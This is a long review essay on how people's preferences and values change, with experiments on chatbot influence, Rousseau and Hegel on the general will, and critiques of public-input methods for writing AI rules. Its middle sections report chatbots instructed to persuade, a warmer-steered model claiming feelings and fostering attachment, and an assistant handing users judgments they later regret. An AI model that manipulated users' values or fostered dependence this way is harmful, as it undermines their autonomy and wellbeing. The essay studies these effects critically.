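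On average, 6 to 20 per cent of a person's answers to a repeated pair differed from their usual answer. People were least consistent when the pair involved many trade-offs. The earlier *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar range of 10 to 18 per cent for controversial cases.

The whole range that Keswani and colleagues observed could come from people with fixed preferences who find some pairs close, so these numbers alone don't show that preferences change. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with constant preferences still sometimes chooses the option she favours less. She does so 6 per cent of the time when the difference in reward is 2.75, and 20 per cent of the time when it is 1.4.

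Comparing a person's answers over time helps to separate noise from real change. If answers vary only because of noise, a person's first session should resemble her fifth as closely as it resembles her second. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed less as the sessions got further apart. The correlation between agreement and the time separating sessions was weak, at −0.12, so answers did drift, but not by much for most people.

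Individuals differed widely from the average. For 147 people, both the repeated answers and the fitted models were relatively stable, and the models came to depend on fewer facts. These people may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have tired and taken short cuts. For another 153, both were unstable, and the weight the models gave to each fact kept shifting. Some of these people may have thought each case through afresh. Others may have paid little attention, since the group answered faster than people whose answers varied but whose models stayed the same. A standard preference model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

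As with annotator drift, a system should follow people's latest answers only if their answers changed because they were learning, not just getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, even when they collect them repeatedly, and that people also need to give their reasons.

People can also change their answers while their values stay the same. *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (Chen, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes small experiments about scarce medical supplies in an imaginary epidemic, in which people's preferences depended on earlier allocations and their effects. Someone who thinks hospitals should take turns will favour a different hospital each week while still holding that belief.

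### Ten minutes with a chatbot

By early 2025, researchers had done little work on how AI systems change preferences, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) observed in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They had mostly studied persuasion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. This effect is large and lasting, but it concerns beliefs about facts, and someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked may still want the same things as before.

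AI writing assistants can shift the opinions of people who use them. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society with the help of an assistant that favoured one side. Both their texts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. In later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, most participants didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. People's opinions about social media depend on both their beliefs about its effects and their values, and these experiments can't separate the two.

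McElfresh, Conitzer and colleagues at Duke University's Moral AI Lab changed people's judgments without telling them anything new about the choice. After answering some questions, participants received a randomly assigned assessment of their morality that supposedly came from an AI system. Those who read that they would care more about life expectancy then favoured kidney patients with longer to live. The effect was stronger when the assessment supposedly came from expert psychologists. An AI assistant that tells a user she values good design might similarly influence her next choice, because people decide what they want partly from descriptions of themselves.

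Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can shift values without taking a side. Two hundred American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. After each of three dilemmas, they filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think but not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

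The main score was the weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. If $\mu$ is a group's average score before (1) or after (2) the AI system appeared, the effect of conversation is

$$\tau = (\mu_{\text{chat},2} - \mu_{\text{chat},1}) - (\mu_{\text{read},2} - \mu_{\text{read},1}).$$

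Subtracting the readers' change removes any effect of repeating the task. On a six-point questionnaire scale, $\tau$ was between 0.31 and 0.43 for the three chatbots, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Most of $\tau$ came from higher ratings for ambition and success, while raw ratings for concern for others barely fell.

By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the difference had almost vanished. The conversation had evidently made people more aware of some of their values for a while. This could still matter to someone making an important decision at the time. The chatbot users also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers, so the extra thinking time may have caused part of the shift.

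Influence can last longer when a chatbot is instructed to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments shifted them for two weeks. They also cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to shift people's values, for instance by asking them to analyse why they held one. The effects were small to medium, and those of one half-hour session were still detectable four weeks later.

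### A month with a chatbot

Longer trials have looked at a narrower preference, for talking to an AI system instead of a person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who talked to the chatbot chose a chatbot for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who talked to a stranger. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally preferred.

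Much of this looks like learning. After talking to the chatbot, people rated its emotional support almost one standard deviation higher than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human later rated the chatbot as highly as its supporters had at the start. They may have wanted a sympathetic listener all along and changed their minds about where to find one.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (The two questions were separate, so people could choose both.) The change depended on what people discussed. Among those told to discuss personal matters, the preference for AI rose by 11.6 points and the preference for humans fell by 10.3.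 Among those who discussed impersonal topics, neither changed much, even though they also used the chatbot every day.

The results warrant caution, partly because most of the more than 2,500 people who enrolled dropped out or didn't meet the conditions for inclusion. Among those who remained, 31.6 per cent of the personal group already chose AI before the trial began, compared with 20.2 per cent of the impersonal group. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but it suggests that the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also asked participants whom they would talk to, but didn't check whom they actually talked to.

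A trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, does more to separate wants from beliefs. They altered the internal workings of an open language model to make it warmer or colder by degrees. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship, while the coldest was formal and distant. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

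At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though a single conversation had no clear effect on that inclination.

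For 23 per cent of participants, the wish for the chatbot grew while their enjoyment of it fell. If they had only been learning how much they enjoyed it, that wish should have faded too. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. By the end, these people wanted the chatbot less if pleasure is the essence of desire, but probably more if desire is a disposition to act.

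But users of the warm versions also came to see the chatbot more as a friend, and their belief that AI systems are really conscious rose by about 5 points. Missing a companion is more reasonable if it is conscious, so the new want may rest partly on this new belief. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. Still, these results are the best signs so far that an AI system can create a want that outlasts the enjoyment it began with. Four weeks of use brought no detectable improvement in people's emotional or social health.

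*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, found that people in all the groups felt closer to the chatbot and volunteered more information about themselves as the sessions went on. Closeness may have led people to confide, or the reverse, and the study's design can't separate the two.

### Handing over the judgment

Outside experiments, people sometimes ask chatbots to judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for cases where the model might distort a person's value judgments, for example by calling someone's partner toxic when the person had asked who was in the right. About one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential for such distortion. Even at that low rate, a service with many millions of conversations a week would produce thousands of these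 cases weekly.

Users tended to rate such conversations higher than ordinary ones, but ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had adopted the model's judgment and acted on it. A reward model trained on immediate reactions could therefore learn to give high scores to verdicts that people later regret.

Deferring to a judgment is different from acquiring a new value. If Ruth lets her assistant decide whether Nora has treated her unfairly, she still wants fair friends but relies on the assistant to recognise them. She may get worse at judging fairness herself, and her idea of it may gradually come to match the assistant's. Single conversations can't reveal these changes, because they would show up only in how the same person judged her friends a year later.

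### Which layer moves

The evidence for change is strongest near the surface, where a want concerns a particular song, price or listener.

| Evidence | What moved | Over what time |
|---|---|---|
| Music market | Which songs people tried | One visit |
| Random prices | Stated prices, but hardly the rankings | Minutes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Values in use during a decision | Minutes |
| Keswani and colleagues | Answers to hard cases, and some people's criteria | Two weeks |
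| Shi and colleagues | Choice of a listener, largely through beliefs | Minutes to a month |
| Kirk and colleagues | The wish for a chatbot's company | A month |
| Fijian and Brazilian television | Bodily ideals, and the number of children people had | Years |
| German reunification | What people want from the state | Decades |

Lasting changes in a person's values are the hardest to find. The New Zealand and American surveys suggest that they are uncommon over a few years, and the German study suggests that a whole political system takes decades to produce them, if it produces them at all. A designer can therefore usually treat Ruth's basic values as fixed while an assistant helps her choose a phone. But the designer can't safely treat Ruth's desire for the assistant's company as fixed, because a month may be enough to change it.

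The AI trials could easily have missed slow changes. If the gap between East and West Germans closes steadily over 20 to 40 years, it shrinks by between 1/480 and 1/240 of its original size each month. A four-week trial of life in a reunified Germany would have found no change, and researchers might have concluded that institutions don't affect what people want. Tomašev and colleagues have simulated populations living with AI assistants, but their results depend on how strongly they assume an assistant influences its user's values. Nobody has yet followed real users for long enough to measure this influence.

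## Whether a society's will can be found without forming it

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system's role to agree on its norms. That requires finding out what many people agree on, and the search may change what they think. Rousseau faced a version of this problem in *The Social Contract*. He held that people remain free under a law only if it expresses their general will, which is what they will as members of a community. He didn't think anyone could find it just by adding up what each person wants.

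### A well for three citizens

In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, Rousseau distinguishes the will of all, which is the sum of people's private wills, from the general will, which considers only the common interest. He says that if we take away from the private wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the general will remains as the sum of the differences.

On one reading, this works like bookkeeping. Nora, Ruth and Tom live in a village without a well, and digging one would cost 300 pounds. Each wants the well but wants the other two to pay for it. The table shows how far each demand is from an equal share of 100 pounds.

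| | Nora pays | Ruth pays | Tom pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nora's demand | −100 | +50 | +50 |
| Ruth's demand | +50 | −100 | +50 |
| Tom's demand | +50 | +50 | −100 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exemptions cancel out and the well remains, with each person paying 100 pounds. Nobody asked for that arrangement, but it gives all three the well they want and treats them alike.

Scholars disagree about whether Rousseau meant this. He speaks of a sum of differences, but in the example the differences cancel out, leaving only what everyone agreed on. According to *The will of all*, a University of Waterloo lecture on the book, the general will is a fact about the common interest that most people may not know. If the only water under the village is foul, all three can be wrong to want a well, and cancelling their exemptions won't correct the mistake.

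In 1988, Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld proposed another reading, in which citizens vote on what the common good requires and their errors cancel out. It relies on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a younger contemporary of Rousseau. If 99 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Rousseau gives this reading some support when he says that citizens voting on a law are asked whether it conforms to the general will, not whether they like it. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

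None of these readings removes the desires that society has given everyone. Suppose all three villagers want a marble well because the next village has a stone one. Their *amour-propre* gives them the same desire, so nothing cancels out in the tally, and the marble counts as part of the general will.

### Why Rousseau feared factions

Rousseau wanted citizens to have adequate information because he thought a people is often deceived about its own good, though never corrupted. He also wanted them to decide without forming factions. If Nora and Ruth agree beforehand that Tom should pay for everything, each demands −100 for herself, −100 for her ally and +200 for Tom. Added to Tom's old demand, the totals are −150, −150 and +300, which no longer cancel. If they vote, Tom pays 300 pounds.

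Factions do similar damage on Condorcet's reading. If the 99 voters join three equal blocs and follow their leaders, there are really only three votes. With each leader right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that the majority is right falls to

$$3(0.6)^2(0.4) + (0.6)^3 = 0.648.$$

Rousseau similarly says that when factions form, there are only as many votes as there are associations. If a state can't avoid factions, he wants it to have many of them, of equal size.

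He goes further and imagines informed citizens who don't communicate with one another while they decide. Readers dispute whether he meant to exclude all discussion or only deals like Nora and Ruth's. Either way, he worried that people who talk first will vote for what somebody else has led them to want. But keeping citizens from talking while they decide doesn't undo the ways others shaped their wants in the years before the vote.

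### The lawgiver's circle

Rousseau says that a people always wills its own good but doesn't always see it, so a lawgiver has to draft its first laws. The lawgiver faces a circular problem, because good laws need citizens who already care about the common interest, and people come to care about it by living under good laws.

Rousseau therefore says the lawgiver must be able to change human nature, turning people who are each complete in themselves into parts of a larger whole. He can't use force, because he holds no office. He can't use proof either, because people can't follow the argument for the education until they have had it. Rousseau's solution is for the lawgiver to credit the gods with his own wisdom, and so persuade people without convincing them.

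This resembles the tutor's management of Emile, except that the lawgiver only drafts the laws. Rousseau insists that nobody can know whether a draft agrees with the general will until the people have voted on it freely. He also praises Lycurgus, Sparta's legendary lawgiver, for giving up his throne before writing its laws. Still, voters who believe a god wrote the draft aren't judging it on its merits.

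Rousseau admits that any impostor can buy an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear, but he thinks only a true lawgiver's institutions last. The first citizens can't wait to see whether their laws last, and lasting would be weak evidence of a true lawgiver anyway, since laws may last because they have produced people who no longer think of objecting.

Hegel tries to escape the circle by denying that any society starts from nothing. He calls the question of who is to frame the constitution meaningless, because it presupposes a heap of separate individuals with no constitution. Real peoples, he argues, already have customs and laws and can only alter them. Hegel says that the constitution Napoleon gave Spain was more rational than what the Spaniards had before, but that they rejected it as alien because they weren't yet educated up to its level.

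This is more believable as history than Rousseau's founder. Laws and citizens can form each other by small steps, so neither has to come first. But it doesn't follow, as Hegel concludes, that people should regard the constitution as something divine and constant even though it came into being in time. If it grew by alteration, people have good reason to ask who made the latest change and whom it suited.

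### Respect and contempt for public opinion

In section 258 of the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel credits Rousseau with making the will the principle of the state. But he argues that Rousseau took the individual's will as given and built the general will out of it, so that the state became a contract resting on people's opinions and arbitrary consent. Hegel wanted the general will to mean what is rational in willing, whether or not individuals have consciously chosen it. He thought the French revolutionaries had tried to rebuild a state from nothing on Rousseau's principle, and had ended in the Terror.

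Hegel's description of Rousseau is only half fair. Rousseau distinguishes the general will from the will of all, so the general will can't simply be a total of individual wishes, and Hegel praises this distinction in his lectures on logic. Hegel's description fits Rousseau's procedure better, because Rousseau gives citizens no way to find the general will except by voting individually.

In his discussion of public opinion, in sections 316 to 318, Hegel says that people have a right to judge public affairs and say what they think. He thinks their opinions, which such votes express, contain the real needs of a society and its basic sense of justice, mixed with ignorance, accident and private cleverness. Public opinion has no standard of its own for separating these, so he thinks it deserves both respect and contempt. A crowd complaining about the price of bread may be right that something is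 unjust but wrong about who caused it. In a passage from his lectures, Hegel adds that the great man of an age tells the age what its will is and carries out that will.

Each theory can be exploited by someone who claims to know the people's will better than they do. Rousseau says that a citizen who refuses to obey the general will may be "forced to be free", and a ruler can use that phrase against anyone who disagrees with him. The ruler at least needs a vote first, whereas Hegel's official can keep whatever opinions suit him and dismiss the rest as the contemptible part of public opinion. Hegel relied on representative assemblies and open debate to educate both the public and its officials, but he gave neither the public nor an opposition the power to remove a government that had misread the public's will.

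### A public constitution for a chatbot

AI developers now face this question in practice, because a few companies write rules for systems that hundreds of millions of people use. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write such rules. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

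The researchers didn't simply take the most popular statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting records, and each statement $s$ received a score for what Polis calls group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

The score is the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. A statement that 98 per cent of the larger group and 65 per cent of the smaller one support has 87 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.64. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement gets in, even though the first has slightly more support overall.

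This is close to Rousseau's cancelling, since it discards what divides the groups and keeps what they share. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. For example, if the software finds only two groups, people with a rare disability would be scattered between them and easy to outvote.

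Engineers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the lists of principles a model learns to judge its own answers by. One used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. It is unclear whether the public's principles caused these differences, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a particular principle. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to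 Claude's own constitution.

Polis mostly records views as they stand. Participants read one another's statements but didn't argue, and nobody measured whether their opinions changed. The researchers still helped shape the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, reworded others, and set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, to match Anthropic's. They think their opening statements made little difference among 275, which is plausible. The cut-off mattered more, because it determined how many ideas were included and how much disagreement about them was allowed.

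### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Around 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Participants, who weren't asked to read the Spec, saw between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

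People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a second automated process turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. A later page, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in.

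The survey was designed to record individual preferences and involved no discussion. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged each case without weighing one principle against another, and that its methods don't capture how principles shift over time. The 80 per cent figure is also ambiguous in a way that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The Spec may match what people independently want from a chatbot, or people may have learned from chatbots what a good answer looks like. OpenAI recruited people with varying experience of AI, so it could check whether heavy users agree with the Spec more than people who hardly use it. That comparison would be imperfect, because people who already like the answers are more likely to become heavy users.

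Rousseau's lawgiver drafts laws for the people to decide on, but here OpenAI both drafted the rules and decided on them, using judgments the public supplied. OpenAI's reason is that someone ranking one answer can't see risks that appear only at scale, such as mass political manipulation. That is a good reason for review by people who can see those risks. But OpenAI also admits it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and its reason is a weaker justification for that.

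### Which value is wiser?

A list of principles that everyone accepts may give a model little guidance. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) that, under the public constitution, a model should choose the response with "the most good qualities". They also object to averaging on principle, because people's values improve as they meet new situations, and averaging present opinion discards what some of them have already learned.

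Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, begins with an interview. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and let each choose one of three requests to an AI system. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. A GPT-4 chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to in replying, and about choices in their own lives that involved similar concerns. It then wrote a card describing the value behind their answers. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

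Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moves from one value to another. They said whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else. When most of them said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and about 100 arrows.

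To pick a winner, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows. Suppose most people judge "listen first" wiser than "state the rules", and a smaller number who saw a different story judge "help her make an informed choice" wiser than "listen first". "Listen first" would win a simple count, but the informed choice would win under PageRank because the support for "listen first" passes on to it. In the study, women who had considered an abortion most often named "informed autonomy" as their value. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

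This is an ingenious response to Hegel's complaint that public opinion can't pick out its own best part, because the public does the sorting without anyone appointing experts. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, roughly the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position, and they rated the process above Polis on every question about legitimacy that the researchers compared.

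However, some of the agreement may come from a change of subject. A participant might start with "abortion is murder", and the chatbot might then ask what she would attend to when talking to the girl. Her card may end up being about helping the girl find older people with more experience of life. She can sincerely endorse this card and still think abortion is murder. She and her opponents agree on something about giving advice, which is useful for a chatbot, but the process hasn't reconciled them about abortion.

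Klingefjord and colleagues want the process to capture moral learning, and 70.3 per cent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But the researchers didn't compare participants' own values before and after, so the arrows record approval of a fictional person's change in values. They instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. To test this, one could write a second story for each pair of values in which the person moves the opposite way. If readers approve of both changes, the votes measure how persuasive the stories are. In 2024 the researchers said they were training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer it.

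### A machine that drafts common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) measured how people's views changed. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and a system called the Habermas Machine. The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions will come to agree.

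In a typical session, five people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like votes in an election. The participants, who never spoke to one another, then ranked the leading drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and chose among revised versions.

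When the machine competed with participants trained and paid to mediate, groups preferred its statement 56 per cent of the time. More important here, opinions converged. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. Average agreement rose by about 8 points, as if one group in five had moved from the first split to the second. Agreement didn't rise in other groups, where people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so it was evidently working on a joint statement that brought people closer.

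The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29 per cent on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of those discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

The strongest evidence about a public's will comes from a trial with 200 people selected to resemble the UK population by the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that participants' views shifted in the same direction.

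To test whether the AI mediator had pushed groups towards a view, Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning one way also moved that way. They found no clear relationship. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the estimate was in the worrying direction and a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect. The test also covered only which side a statement leaned towards, and a balanced statement can still influence people by making one consideration easier to remember than the rest. In an exploratory analysis, views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, so the influence may come from mediation in general rather than anything specific to AI.

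Rousseau might have liked the separate rooms, because nobody in them can form a faction or shout down a shy neighbour. But every message passes through one mediator, whereas a faction is only one voice among several. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes a more Hegelian criticism, arguing that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. A person can read a fair summary of her opinion without being recognised by the people who disagree with her.

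*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, accepts that such mediation may do little to build trust or empathy. It also considers how to include far more people. A thousand residents could work at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would then look for agreement among tables, and later among clusters of tables. People could inspect the statement at each level. The essay warns that statements written to win approval from so many people might be short and bland, the same problem as with "the most good qualities".

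### Is the change a flaw or the purpose?

If a trial is meant to measure what the public thinks, any change of opinion it causes is an error. The 200 people in the British trial resembled the population when they arrived, but almost nobody else in the country went through the three sessions that followed. The finding that 75 per cent wanted fewer prisoners therefore describes the participants, not the United Kingdom. A minister who cited it as the will of the people would be claiming support she didn't have. She could also influence the result by choosing the mediator and the questions, then treat it as a mandate.

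Defenders of deliberation reply that the first figure isn't worth protecting. Many people have never thought about prison policy for more than a few minutes, and Ghafouri and colleagues' study of inconsistent annotators suggests that an answer is worth little without a settled opinion behind it. On this view, a procedure that left participants unchanged would have wasted their time. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* argues that researchers should let participants question the frame of the research, ask for reasons and revise their interpretations together, not just collect their perspectives within a fixed frame. Hegel would call this *Bildung*, the education of desire and judgment through shared institutions.

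The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company that wants to know whether its current rules surprise people needs their existing views. A body choosing new rules for everyone has more reason to ask what people think after they have heard from those the rules would affect. It should publish the figures from before and after deliberation, and describe the later ones as the judgment of people who deliberated.

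Even if deliberation is meant to change people's views, not every change is good, and agreement is a poor sign that one is. *Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens* presents a formal model in which a round of discussion can turn consensus into disagreement. For example, Nora may support a new road for the jobs and Tom for the shorter journey, but after each considers the other's perspective, one of them may turn against it. They have learned something, but a system trained to maximise approval of its statements isn't rewarded for helping them learn it. Tessler and colleagues answer that people may approve of a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is possible, but the training rewards approval whatever the reason for it.

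Repeating the process under different influences would give better evidence, as the music experiment did by running eight copies of the same website. Several assemblies could discuss prisons, some with AI mediators from different developers and some with human mediators. If they all moved towards fewer prisoners, the most likely explanation would be the reasons they had heard. If they moved in different directions, the mediators had probably formed the will they reported. The British groups that shifted together had all used the same AI mediator. The researchers also surveyed them immediately afterwards, so the shifts may have faded as quickly as those in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

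Rousseau's restriction on the lawgiver would be useful in any of these methods. Whoever drafts the result could submit it to a free vote among people who took no part in the process, and so haven't been changed by it, and let them reject it. Neither Anthropic's public constitution nor OpenAI's amendments went through such a vote. The people who ran the process would have done less to shape the will expressed in the vote, but it still wouldn't be a will that nobody had formed, since the voters would have been influenced by their upbringing and the chatbots they use.
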